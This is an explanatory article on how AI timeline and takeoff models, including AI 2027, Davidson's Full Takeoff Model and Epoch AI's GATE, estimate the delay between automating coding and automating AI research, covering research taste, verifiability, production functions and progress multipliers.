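# How AI timeline and takeoff models treat the gap between automated coding and automated research

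## What separates automating code from automating research

AI timeline models forecast when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, and takeoff models forecast how fast it will improve after that. Several of the best-known models, including those behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, focus on the ability to do AI research, which would let an AI speed up the development of its successors. They predict that AI will take over programming first and only later the judgement about what to program, which includes choosing which ideas to test, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. Depending on the assumptions, the gap between the two is zero, a few months or several years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest forecast from the AI 2027 group, predicts that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point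 in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

### The research loop

Research at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs in a loop. Someone has an idea for a better training method, someone writes the code, the code runs on the company's chips, and the team uses the results to choose what to try next. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, describes the usual experiment as training a new model from scratch with a change to the method and seeing whether the model comes out better. Researchers have plenty of ideas but no way to tell in advance which are good, and they run fewer trials than they would like because each one takes engineering time and computing power.

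In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sketch a typical month at an AI company. Most of the company's computing power goes into one large training run. Several teams share the rest, the experiment compute, and each trains about one small model a week. In between, individual researchers run even smaller trials to debug their code. Ideas that work at one size are tried at the next, and a few eventually go into the main run. The chips are rarely idle, because other teams run experiments while one team writes code, so a team that learns to code faster will not have spare chips to use.

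Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the research loop into experiment implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring experiments, and experiment selection, which means thinking up and ranking experiments and interpreting their results. Research taste is skill at selection combined with a sense of which broad directions are promising. The models represent it as the value a laboratory gains per experiment, so a researcher with twice the taste learns as much from fifty experiments as a colleague does from a hundred.

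The time researchers spend on a task is a poor guide to how much automating it would speed up research. Implementation takes up most of their working day. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, but regarded both as crucial. Suppose implementation takes half of everyone's time and AI makes it instantaneous. Research then goes only twice as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. If AI instead chose experiments that were four times as valuable, progress would be four times as fast, even with no change in the speed of implementation. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this point against critics who invoke Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole.

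Two categories are a simplification. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on an American catalogue of occupations, lists more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). It breaks down tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about them. It also warns forecasters against extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, which for most of the past few years has been coding.

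### Why forecasters expect coding to fall first

Epoch AI's interviewees all agreed that automation over the following five years would centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same order because models already have a great deal of code to learn from, and because code is comparatively easy to evaluate, so developers can create more practice material. Tests can check code within minutes, but it may take weeks of costly training runs to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, or years, until other researchers have either built on it or dropped it.

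Coding and research differ in verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can check an output and so use it as a training signal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026 about software engineering (SWE), argues that easy checking helps in two ways. During training, the company can automatically reward a model for work that passes. On the job, the model can write and run its own tests and fix what fails, so it can recover from most mistakes and make a lot of progress even with mediocre judgement. Redwood Research thinks that most of the drop in performance on harder-to-check tasks comes from losing this ability to check work on the job. It sees a large drop from tasks that the AI can check for itself to tasks that only its developer can readily check, and a much smaller drop from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to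 check.

The post's author estimated the size of the effect using the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI completes half the time. The estimated horizon was about twenty times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on the general task suite of METR, an independent evaluator. The author had expected a factor of four. In informal trials, the AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two very large software projects. On an AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, held back mostly by weakness at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

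That research task also had an easy automatic check, so verifiability cannot be the whole difference. Redwood Research treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension. Some implementation work is also hard to check. Speeding up a full-scale training run is engineering, but confirming that the faster version is still correct takes expensive experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland add the example of writing secure, clean code that does what the supervising scientist intended, which no simple test can confirm. They also suggest ways to train research taste against checkable outcomes. A model could predict an experiment's result before it runs, or be trained on data that stops six months ago and asked which lines of research have since paid off. They concede that reliable answers for these exercises are hard to get.

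Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested the split more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for running experiments to work on each. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers they produced were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

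The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but tested them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, with more than half of the model budget unspent at the end. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults along the way, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents lacked judgement about what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and already had their own answers. Still, a repeat on one of the papers with a different company's model failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with newer models, so the finding may soon be out of date.

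### From a gap in skill to a stretch of time

A model needs a scale before it can put dates on any of this. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power, and partly because better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same computing power. The latter is software progress. Forecasters combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

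Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company that doubles its training compute and halves the compute its methods need for a given result has four times as much effective compute. Milestones can be placed on this scale. For instance, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and calls an AI at that point an automated coder. Experiment compute is not a factor in effective compute, but it affects how quickly software efficiency rises because it is an input to research.

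Software efficiency also gets harder to raise as researchers use up the easier discoveries. If a laboratory's staff stays the same size, a year's work adds a tenth to its stock of research after ten years, but only a twentieth after twenty. If each doubling of the stock produces a fixed improvement, progress slows unless the research effort keeps growing, and a one-off doubling of effort speeds it up only temporarily. The timelines model behind AI 2027 implicitly assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the successor model, which corrects this mistake. The correction, along with lower estimates of how much AI helps research in the early stages, moved the typical forecast for automated coding about two years later.

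Estimating the calendar time between milestones requires two more quantities. Human-only time is how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, with a fixed staff and fixed computing power. The progress multiplier (later posts call it software research uplift) is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If one week with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Coding uplift, the speedup to the engineers' coding alone, is larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding a hundred times faster would make research only about five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about the results.

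The basic sum is a division:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

The main gap in AI 2027 is between a superhuman coder, which does the best engineer's coding work thirty times faster and in many copies, and a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate is that crossing this gap, if it exists at all, would take four years with human researchers only. They estimate that AI initially speeds up the work by a factor of 5, which reduces the four years to 0.8 years, or a little under ten months. An error in either estimate carries over fully to the result. With the same speedup, their 80% range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years becomes a range of just under four months to two years.

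That sum holds the multiplier constant, when the AI doing the helping is itself improving. The general version adds up many small steps, each at its own speed:

T = ∫ dh / m(h), from h = 0 to h = H

T is the calendar time, H is the total human-only time, and m(h) is the multiplier once the project has made the progress that humans alone would make in h years. If the multiplier grows exponentially from 5 to 25 over the four years' worth of work, T is 0.4 years, half of what a constant multiplier of 5 would give. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation also raises the multiplier from 5 to 25, but it draws the human-only time from a range and includes a 15% chance of no gap. Its median calendar time is 0.3 years.

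### Labour and compute as inputs

The multiplier of 5 still has to come from somewhere. A guess is one source. Another is a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research in its two-input form:

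Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research, L is the cognitive labour of people and AIs, and α sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The most important parameter is ρ, which sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), a measure of how easily one input can replace the other.

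When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements. Each needs the other, and if compute stays fixed there is a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can break through. When ρ is above zero they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The borderline case, ρ = 0, is the Cobb–Douglas function, with no ceiling but with steadily smaller gains. The differences are large. Here is what the formula gives when compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equal, with equal weights:

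| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | infinite | 50.5 times | no ceiling |

The elasticity of 0.7 is an estimate for American manufacturing, and nobody knows how well it applies to AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate the elasticity for AI laboratories.

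Research taste fits awkwardly into this formula. L can represent more workers or faster ones, but choosing better experiments increases what a laboratory learns from each unit of compute. Forethought points out that the economic estimates are based on adding workers, so they don't show what happens when workers get smarter. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to limit progress even with abundant AI labour, but thought that better design and priorities could get a good deal more out of the same chips. Adding coders while compute stays fixed therefore moves a laboratory towards a ceiling on its progress, which better taste raises.

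### What every model has to estimate

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the time between automated coding and automated research depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves afterward, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime. A model that does not estimate these factors separately still relies on implicit assumptions about them.

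The starting level of taste depends largely on whether judgement carries over from one kind of work to another. Second Thoughts reports Lifland's argument that an AI must learn to approach vague problems and notice when it is on the wrong track in order to handle large coding projects, and that these skills should help it in other work. If that is right, the first AI to automate coding may already be close to a good researcher. Redwood Research is more doubtful, and judged in early 2026 that taste did not generalise well between domains.

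The rate at which taste improves is even harder to estimate. Redwood Research tentatively suggests that, outside the domains where companies train a model heavily by trial and reward, taste comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large bodies of data, and that pretraining advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, the gap between automating coding and automating research would be long, unless someone found a good way to train taste directly.

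The CES function gives a low estimate of how much automated coding helps if experiments are the bottleneck. Redwood Research offers a reason for a higher estimate. As it understands things, much of today's progress comes from fairly dull research that needs few clever ideas, and very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed up this research a great deal. Redwood's author thought that, at the pace of early 2026, AI was at least several years from matching the best human researchers' taste. But AI might need only a moderate improvement in taste to start working like those engineers, with people still supplying the ideas.

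## 2023 to early 2025: models that treat research as one more set of tasks to automate

The first models to simulate this process in detail treat research judgement like any other task. They describe work as a long list of tasks, including coding and choosing experiments, and let AI take over more of the list as effective compute grows. The delay between automating coding and automating the rest of research is the time effective compute takes to grow from the level needed for the first to the level needed for the second.

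The best known of these is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson (2023) presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year, and that there are enough chips for it to replace everyone who does the task. Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anyone can change the inputs.

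Epoch AI later built a larger model of its own, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which puts AI development inside a model of the world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment so as to maximise people's long-run welfare.

### How compute turns into automated tasks

Both models start with an estimate of how much effective compute would be enough to train an AI that can do every task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), assuming 2020 algorithms. *GATE* uses 10^36.5. Both figures go back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain and evolution. The largest training run in *GATE* at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost eleven orders of magnitude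 (factors of ten) below that model's requirement.

The other number they need is the point where large-scale automation begins. Davidson puts 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP, which leaves a distance of four orders of magnitude to full automation. *GATE* gives a formula for the share of tasks automated along the way:

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do with effective compute C, f₀ is the share it can do at the outset, C₀ is the effective compute at which that share starts to rise, and T is the effective compute needed to do all tasks. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. By default, f₀ is 10% and C₀ is roughly 10^30.5, six orders of magnitude below T, so each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points.

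The evidence for the size of the distance is thin, as Davidson acknowledges in the full *Takeoff speeds report*. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size would take AI from a fifth of language tasks to all of them, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among humans suggest two or three at most, but they don't account for how AI can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at another. If companies find it hard to automate just part of a job, the distance is shorter, because partial automation becomes practical only shortly before full automation. Davidson settles on four orders of magnitude but would not be surprised by one or eight.

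### How automated tasks speed up research

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that automates some research tasks helps in two ways. People move to the tasks that remain, and the AIs do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. To estimate the second effect, Davidson applies the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section to tasks. If AI has automated a share x of the tasks, the research work done per year rises by a factor between

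1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The lower figure assumes that the AIs only match human output per task, and the upper one assumes that their number is unlimited. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so automating half of the tasks multiplies research work by between 2 and 8. As ρ becomes more negative, the upper figure approaches the lower one, and the formula approaches Amdahl's law.

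Besides cognitive work, the model reserves a fixed share of research tasks for capital, which neither people nor AIs can replace. Capital means machines and equipment in hardware research, and physical compute for running experiments in software research. Even an unlimited number of AIs therefore cannot speed up research beyond a limit set by the available capital. Davidson's "wild guess" for hardware research is that this limit is about 100 times the original pace.

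Research input then has to become better software. Both models use a semi-endogenous growth law, the economists' version of the rule that progress slows unless research keeps growing. *GATE* writes it as:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant that fits the formula to the current pace. The exponent φ sets how quickly discoveries get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research input helps. With the defaults of φ = 0.32 and λ = 0.14, software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year. If research spending stayed flat, the rate would fall to 56% once efficiency had doubled. Keeping it at 70% would require almost five times the spending. A further term slows progress as software nears a maximum efficiency. In Davidson's version of the law, each doubling of cumulative research input produces about 1.25 doublings of software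 efficiency.

In the Full Takeoff Model, better software raises effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated. That automation adds to research input, which improves software further. The model has similar loops for chip design and for the wider economy, since a richer world can spend more on training.

The feedback loop in *GATE* is much less direct. The variable I in its growth law is dollars of research spending. The paper says this avoids having to track human and AI labour separately, and that users who believe in human bottlenecks can lower λ. Automating tasks makes the world richer, and the planner can spend some of that wealth on AI research, but an AI that learns to code does not directly speed up that research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both models as splitting AI research into tasks, which is true of Davidson's model, but the tasks in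 *GATE* are those of the whole economy.

### Where the gap between coding and research sits

Neither model has a parameter for this gap. It falls somewhere between 20% and 100% automation, so this section starts with that whole range. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, once the world recognizes AI's potential, spending on the largest run grows at 97% a year, software efficiency at 31% and computation per dollar at about 25%, its recent rate. These continuous rates sum to 153%, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

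The spending figure cannot last, because much of it comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. Once that share stops rising, the pace drops to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson uses an average of 0.5:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 per year = 8 years

This is how long the crossing would take if nobody used the AIs. It resembles the human-only time of later models, except that it assumes staff and computing power keep growing. In the full simulation, some bottlenecks lengthen the crossing to about 12 years, and AI's own contribution then shortens it to about 5. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges, and the median crossing took about 3 years.

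Estimating the gap between automating coding and automating the rest of research from these figures requires a further assumption. If coding is the easiest half of research, and automation rises in a straight line over the four orders of magnitude, coding is fully automated after 1.5 of them. The remaining 2.5 take five years at the average pace without AI help. If coding is instead the easiest four-fifths of research, the rest takes two years. AI help would shorten both periods. The models give no basis for choosing between these two cases, and they don't specify that coding is automated first.

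The closest published figure covers software and hardware research together. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation of those research tasks is 4.3 years, with an 80% range of 1.6 to 14.6. This is longer than the 2.9 years for the economy as a whole because in some runs research is much easier to automate than other work, so it reaches 20% automation earlier. The 4.3-year median probably overstates the gap between automated coding and automated research, since coding surely accounts for more than a fifth of the tasks.

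### Taste, feedback and experiments

Neither model represents research taste. *GATE* has no experiments at all, only a research budget. The Full Takeoff Model represents experiments only through the compute available to run them, so it would have to count an AI's excellent judgement about which experiments to run as extra labour. Better taste would raise the ceiling that compute imposes, which extra labour cannot do. The model will therefore underestimate how fast research goes once AI has good taste, but it may also underestimate how long AI takes to acquire it. These errors push the predicted delay in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

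Feedback gets slightly more attention, though not as a variable. The *Takeoff speeds report* mentions it among the reasons some tasks might need far more training compute than others. Some tasks have more data from demonstrations or human feedback, and some have answers that are much easier to verify than to produce. The report also discusses horizon length, a measure from Cotra's work of how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. If a model can learn the easier tasks from ten-second episodes but needs month-long episodes for the hardest, those need about five orders of magnitude more compute.

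This is the closest either model comes to accounting for slow feedback. Davidson gives it a weight of only 2 out of 5, because it is debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept, and combines it with the evidence from brains and benchmarks into a single estimate of four orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks research judgement is unusually hard to check can enter a larger number, but the model can't represent judgement as slow to learn and coding as quick to learn.

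### The dates and what moves them

The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model, with Davidson's original settings, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks, in 2040. Davidson's own summary gives 2044 for the best-guess inputs and a median of 2043 across the simulations. In that summary, the best-guess date is about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, which probably explains most of the difference from the 2040 figure. *GATE* includes that option from the start, and the AI Futures Project reports that *GATE*'s median settings lead to 2034.

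Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson assumed. When the AI Futures Project updates the Full Takeoff Model to reflect this, the model's median moves about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift required no new information about how hard it is to automate research.

Davidson ranks the training requirement for full automation as the input that most affects takeoff speed, followed by the distance from 20% to 100% automation. Lowering the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP brings the median date forward from 2043 to 2034, but shortens the time to cross that distance for research tasks only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

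If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider distance makes the crossing slower but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help. The forecast therefore depends on how someone sceptical about AI's research judgement models that doubt. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks delays everything, while lowering the requirement for the easy ones widens the distance just as much but brings the final date closer.

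Davidson ranks substitution between tasks sixth, although the formula above is extremely sensitive to it. The table shows the upper limit on the speedup, assuming unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and no shortage of experiment compute.

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Half of tasks automated | Four-fifths automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Lowest value allowed in *GATE* | 2.3 times | 6.9 times |
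| −0.65 | Default in *GATE* | 5.8 times | 60 times |
| −0.5 | Davidson's best guess | 8 times | 125 times |
| −0.2 | Highest value allowed in *GATE* | 64 times | 15,625 times |

In *GATE* the substitution parameter applies to the whole economy, so it affects AI research only through the budget. Its default comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which are weak evidence of whether a surplus of code can make up for a shortage of good ideas. Substitution probably ranks so low in Davidson's model because it matters only while people still do some tasks, and because the other bottlenecks take effect long before AI labour becomes unlimited.

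### Is one scale enough?

One argument for putting every task on one scale is that nobody has to guess when each skill will arrive. The modeller needs only a starting point, an end point and a speed, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to change. Compute has also been a good guide in the past. *GATE* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1976 that computer vision had about a millionth of the processing power it needed. At the usual rate of progress in chips, closing that gap would take until about 2016, and by then computer vision did work fairly well. The AI Futures Project also thinks that forecasts of this kind have a surprisingly good record. If judgement emerges from scale as earlier abilities did, modelling it separately would add more guesswork than accuracy.

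Both models assume, rather than show, that AI can do any task given enough effective compute, however hard the task is to check. But more chips won't shorten the wait to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Davidson lists the model's omission of data and training environments as a limitation, and lengthens the final forecast by about 30% to account for this and other frictions. The *GATE* paper warns that leaving out data could make its dates too early, especially for complex tasks that depend on physical experiments.

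*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner believes automation might level off before it reaches 100%. The true curve still always reaches 100%, and the planner eventually learns this.

If the curve did level off, the consequences would depend on the same poorly known ρ. If AI could do four-fifths of research but never the rest, Davidson's value would still let research go up to 125 times faster before experiment compute became a limit, and the need for people to choose the experiments would hardly slow it. With ρ at −5, research could go only about 7 times faster. Epoch AI researchers later argued that experiments are the tighter constraint, while the AI Futures Model of December 2025 has a separate equation for research taste.

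## April 2025: AI 2027's step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Unlike Davidson's model and *GATE*, the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with AI 2027 in April 2025 directly estimates the gap between automated coding and automated research. It assumes that the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 story, and that its developer gets no more chips afterwards. Nearly all the numbers are judgements, so the forecast's reliability depends on the reasons behind them.

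### What the two milestones require

An AI system counts as a superhuman coder (SC) if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must meet the same speed and number requirements across all of the best researcher's work.

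An AI that only matched the best coder, at a human pace and price, would therefore not count as an SC. In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion forecast of when the SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each allow six or seven months of progress at the 2024 rate for this last improvement in cost and speed. Once an SC exists, AI coders are already fast and numerous enough, and the main thing still missing is judgement.

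Coding is part of research, so any SAR is also an SC and the gap cannot be negative. It can be zero if coding is the last skill that AI acquires. The size of the gap depends heavily on how much research taste the first SC has, and the two forecasts disagree about this. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to have about as much taste as a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff, while Lifland and Jurkovic expect at least the 50th.

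### What a superhuman coder might still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities:

| What the first SC lacks as a researcher | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Practice that costs no more compute than the SC's own training | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Practice that costs more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
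| Something that present methods cannot teach | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The case for no gap rests partly on people's poor record of predicting which skills AI will acquire first. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that people find hard are often easy to automate, and vice versa. Practice at coding might also carry over to research, if a great scientist differs from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.

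If the SC does lack something, developers would most likely remedy this with new training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results. For example, an AI might have to manage a team of SCs that reproduces a published paper or beats the best known result on some problem. If this training needs no more compute than the SC's did, the work consists of designing, building and testing the environments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take human engineers one to four years.

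But research projects are long, so training on them might mean putting large teams of agents through the equivalent of years of work, compared with months for coding projects. The company has no extra chips, so its researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms that need less compute. This raises the estimate to between 2 and 15 years.

The last possibility is that the obstacle is scientific, and no amount of engineering will remove it. Good researchers learn a lot from a few experiments. An AI's ability to do the same may depend on the design of its network and learning algorithm, and coding may not require that ability. An AI could then become an SC without it and get no further, whatever it practised on.

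### How verifiability enters the estimate

Training environments need ground truth, meaning reliably correct answers to score against, and research tasks could have too little of it for developers to build the environments at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the superhuman coder's developers would already have faced the same problem with the parts of engineering that are hard to check. Their solution for coding might also work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering". If it doesn't, the obstacle becomes scientific, and someone has to invent a training method that works without ground truth.

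The difficulty of checking research therefore enters the forecast only through the probabilities in the table. Even someone certain that research needs a new training method, who puts all the probability on the last row, raises the median only from about three and a half years of human work to about five. A much longer delay requires rejecting the range of 2 to 15 years.

Lifland and Jurkovic place some of the difficulty before the superhuman coder (SC). One step in their forecast is from AI that can complete a month-long software project with clear instructions and tests to AI that can do so from a vague description, without tests. Lifland estimates that this step takes six months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic estimates three, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimate eighteen. The evidence is indirect and comes from how much worse AI does on METR's RE-Bench, a set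 of research engineering tasks, when it can't make many attempts and keep the best.

### Why years and not decades

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect even a scientific obstacle to take years, not decades, because AI research has overcome similar obstacles at that pace. Their example is the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which needed an enormous amount of practice to master Go, to EfficientZero, which learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. They describe this as about a decade's progress, although the two systems appeared in 2016 and 2021. Staff and computing power grew quickly in those years, but the forecast measures human-only time with both held constant, so the same progress would have taken longer by that measure.

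They also draw on their starting assumption that there is an SC by March 2027. In that case, AI has advanced very quickly, and most obstacles serious enough to rule out a SAR in 2027 would have ruled out the SC as well. This is reasonable, but because the estimate assumes that AI masters coding early, it is a poor guide to how long the gap would be if the SC arrived in the 2030s.

The central estimate, 4 human-only years if there is a gap at all, combines the last three possibilities. The forecast's summary table gives 10 years as the top of the 80% range, which is the 90th percentile. A later passage gives 20 years for that percentile, but only the table's figure fits the simulation's results.

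Another part of the forecast allows a check on the 4 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that by the time AI can do the job of a company's median researcher, people have put in about ten years' worth of research at 2025 staffing. They estimate that people would need five more years to get from there to a SAR, which would speed up research about five times as much. Half as much research again, in other words, makes AI labour five times as valuable. Let r be the number of times that AI labour doubles in value when cumulative research doubles. Then:

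human-only years = 10 × (5^(1/r) − 1)

Five years implies an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess, Kokotajlo and Lifland report, was 2 in 2022 and has since come down to 1.2. With r at 2 the formula gives 12 years, and with r at 1.2 it gives 28. (The starting point here is the median researcher, which they place up to three human-only years before the SC.)

AI 2027 defends the higher value of r on the grounds that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. This leaves out abilities that the old algorithms could never have reached with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but AI 2027 says doubling is not enough. That may be right, but these gains are hard to measure, and "years, not decades" depends on them.

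### Where the fivefold speedup comes from

The forecast's other two inputs are the progress multipliers, 5 for an SC and 25 for a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the SC multiplier by asking how a company could use fast, almost free coding to get more out of its limited chips.

The largest gain, 1.5 to 3 times, comes from concentrating on one project at a time. If a company's best team normally gets a fifth of the chips, giving it all of them would speed it up only about 1.5 times, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost immediately, so the team could go about five times faster.

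Automated coding also makes it easier to redesign experiments to need less compute (1.2 to 2 times). The AIs can look for bugs in advance, watch each experiment as it runs and stop it as soon as the result is clear (another 1.2 to 2). They can also build experiments that test several things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of a single AI may share the same blind spots, which would reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). The product of all the factors is 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

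No survey or measurement supports this figure, and the method behind it has a poor record. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the SAR, they got 417, which they set aside as too high. Something similar happened in Forethought's interviews with five AI researchers. The gains the interviewees expected from individual improvements multiplied to an average of about 14, but their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5. If the method overstates the SC's effect by the same factor, the true multiplier is nearer 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem, but point out that they also left out any help an SC might give with choosing experiments.

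Second Thoughts gives a different reason to doubt the figure. Software engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, and automating 80% of their work would make them at most five times as productive. Progress also depends on compute and data, so it would speed up by less than that. A multiplier of 5 would require either much broader automation or better choice of experiments, which an SC by definition need not provide. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list partly answers this, since most of its items save compute rather than engineers' time, but economists dispute how far labour can replace compute.

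### Where the 25 comes from

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland had two more methods. One begins with the company's existing staff and changes them step by step into SARs:

| Change | Effect on progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster, with the same chips | 7 times | Small polls, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 times | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | Survey of eight people |
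| The workers are less diverse | roughly halved | "Wild" guess |
| All four changes | 26 times (90% range 8 to 139) | |

The first step depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research, because researchers who work thirty times faster have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. In an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. In a Slack poll that also covered losing compute, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that research with a tenth of the compute would go 60% as fast.

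Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, arguing that researchers at leading AI companies rely more on compute. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8.) Without the adjustment, the result would have been 14 and the overall multiplier would have doubled, so their judgement made the forecast slower here.

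The third step comes from the survey that matters most for research taste. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median employee. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4 times. Differences in experiment selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of just under 2 for everything else if the two factors multiply.

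Real companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count only half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5. They apply the factor of 3.25 separately at the next milestone, rather than in the step from SC to SAR. That milestone is an AI whose lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

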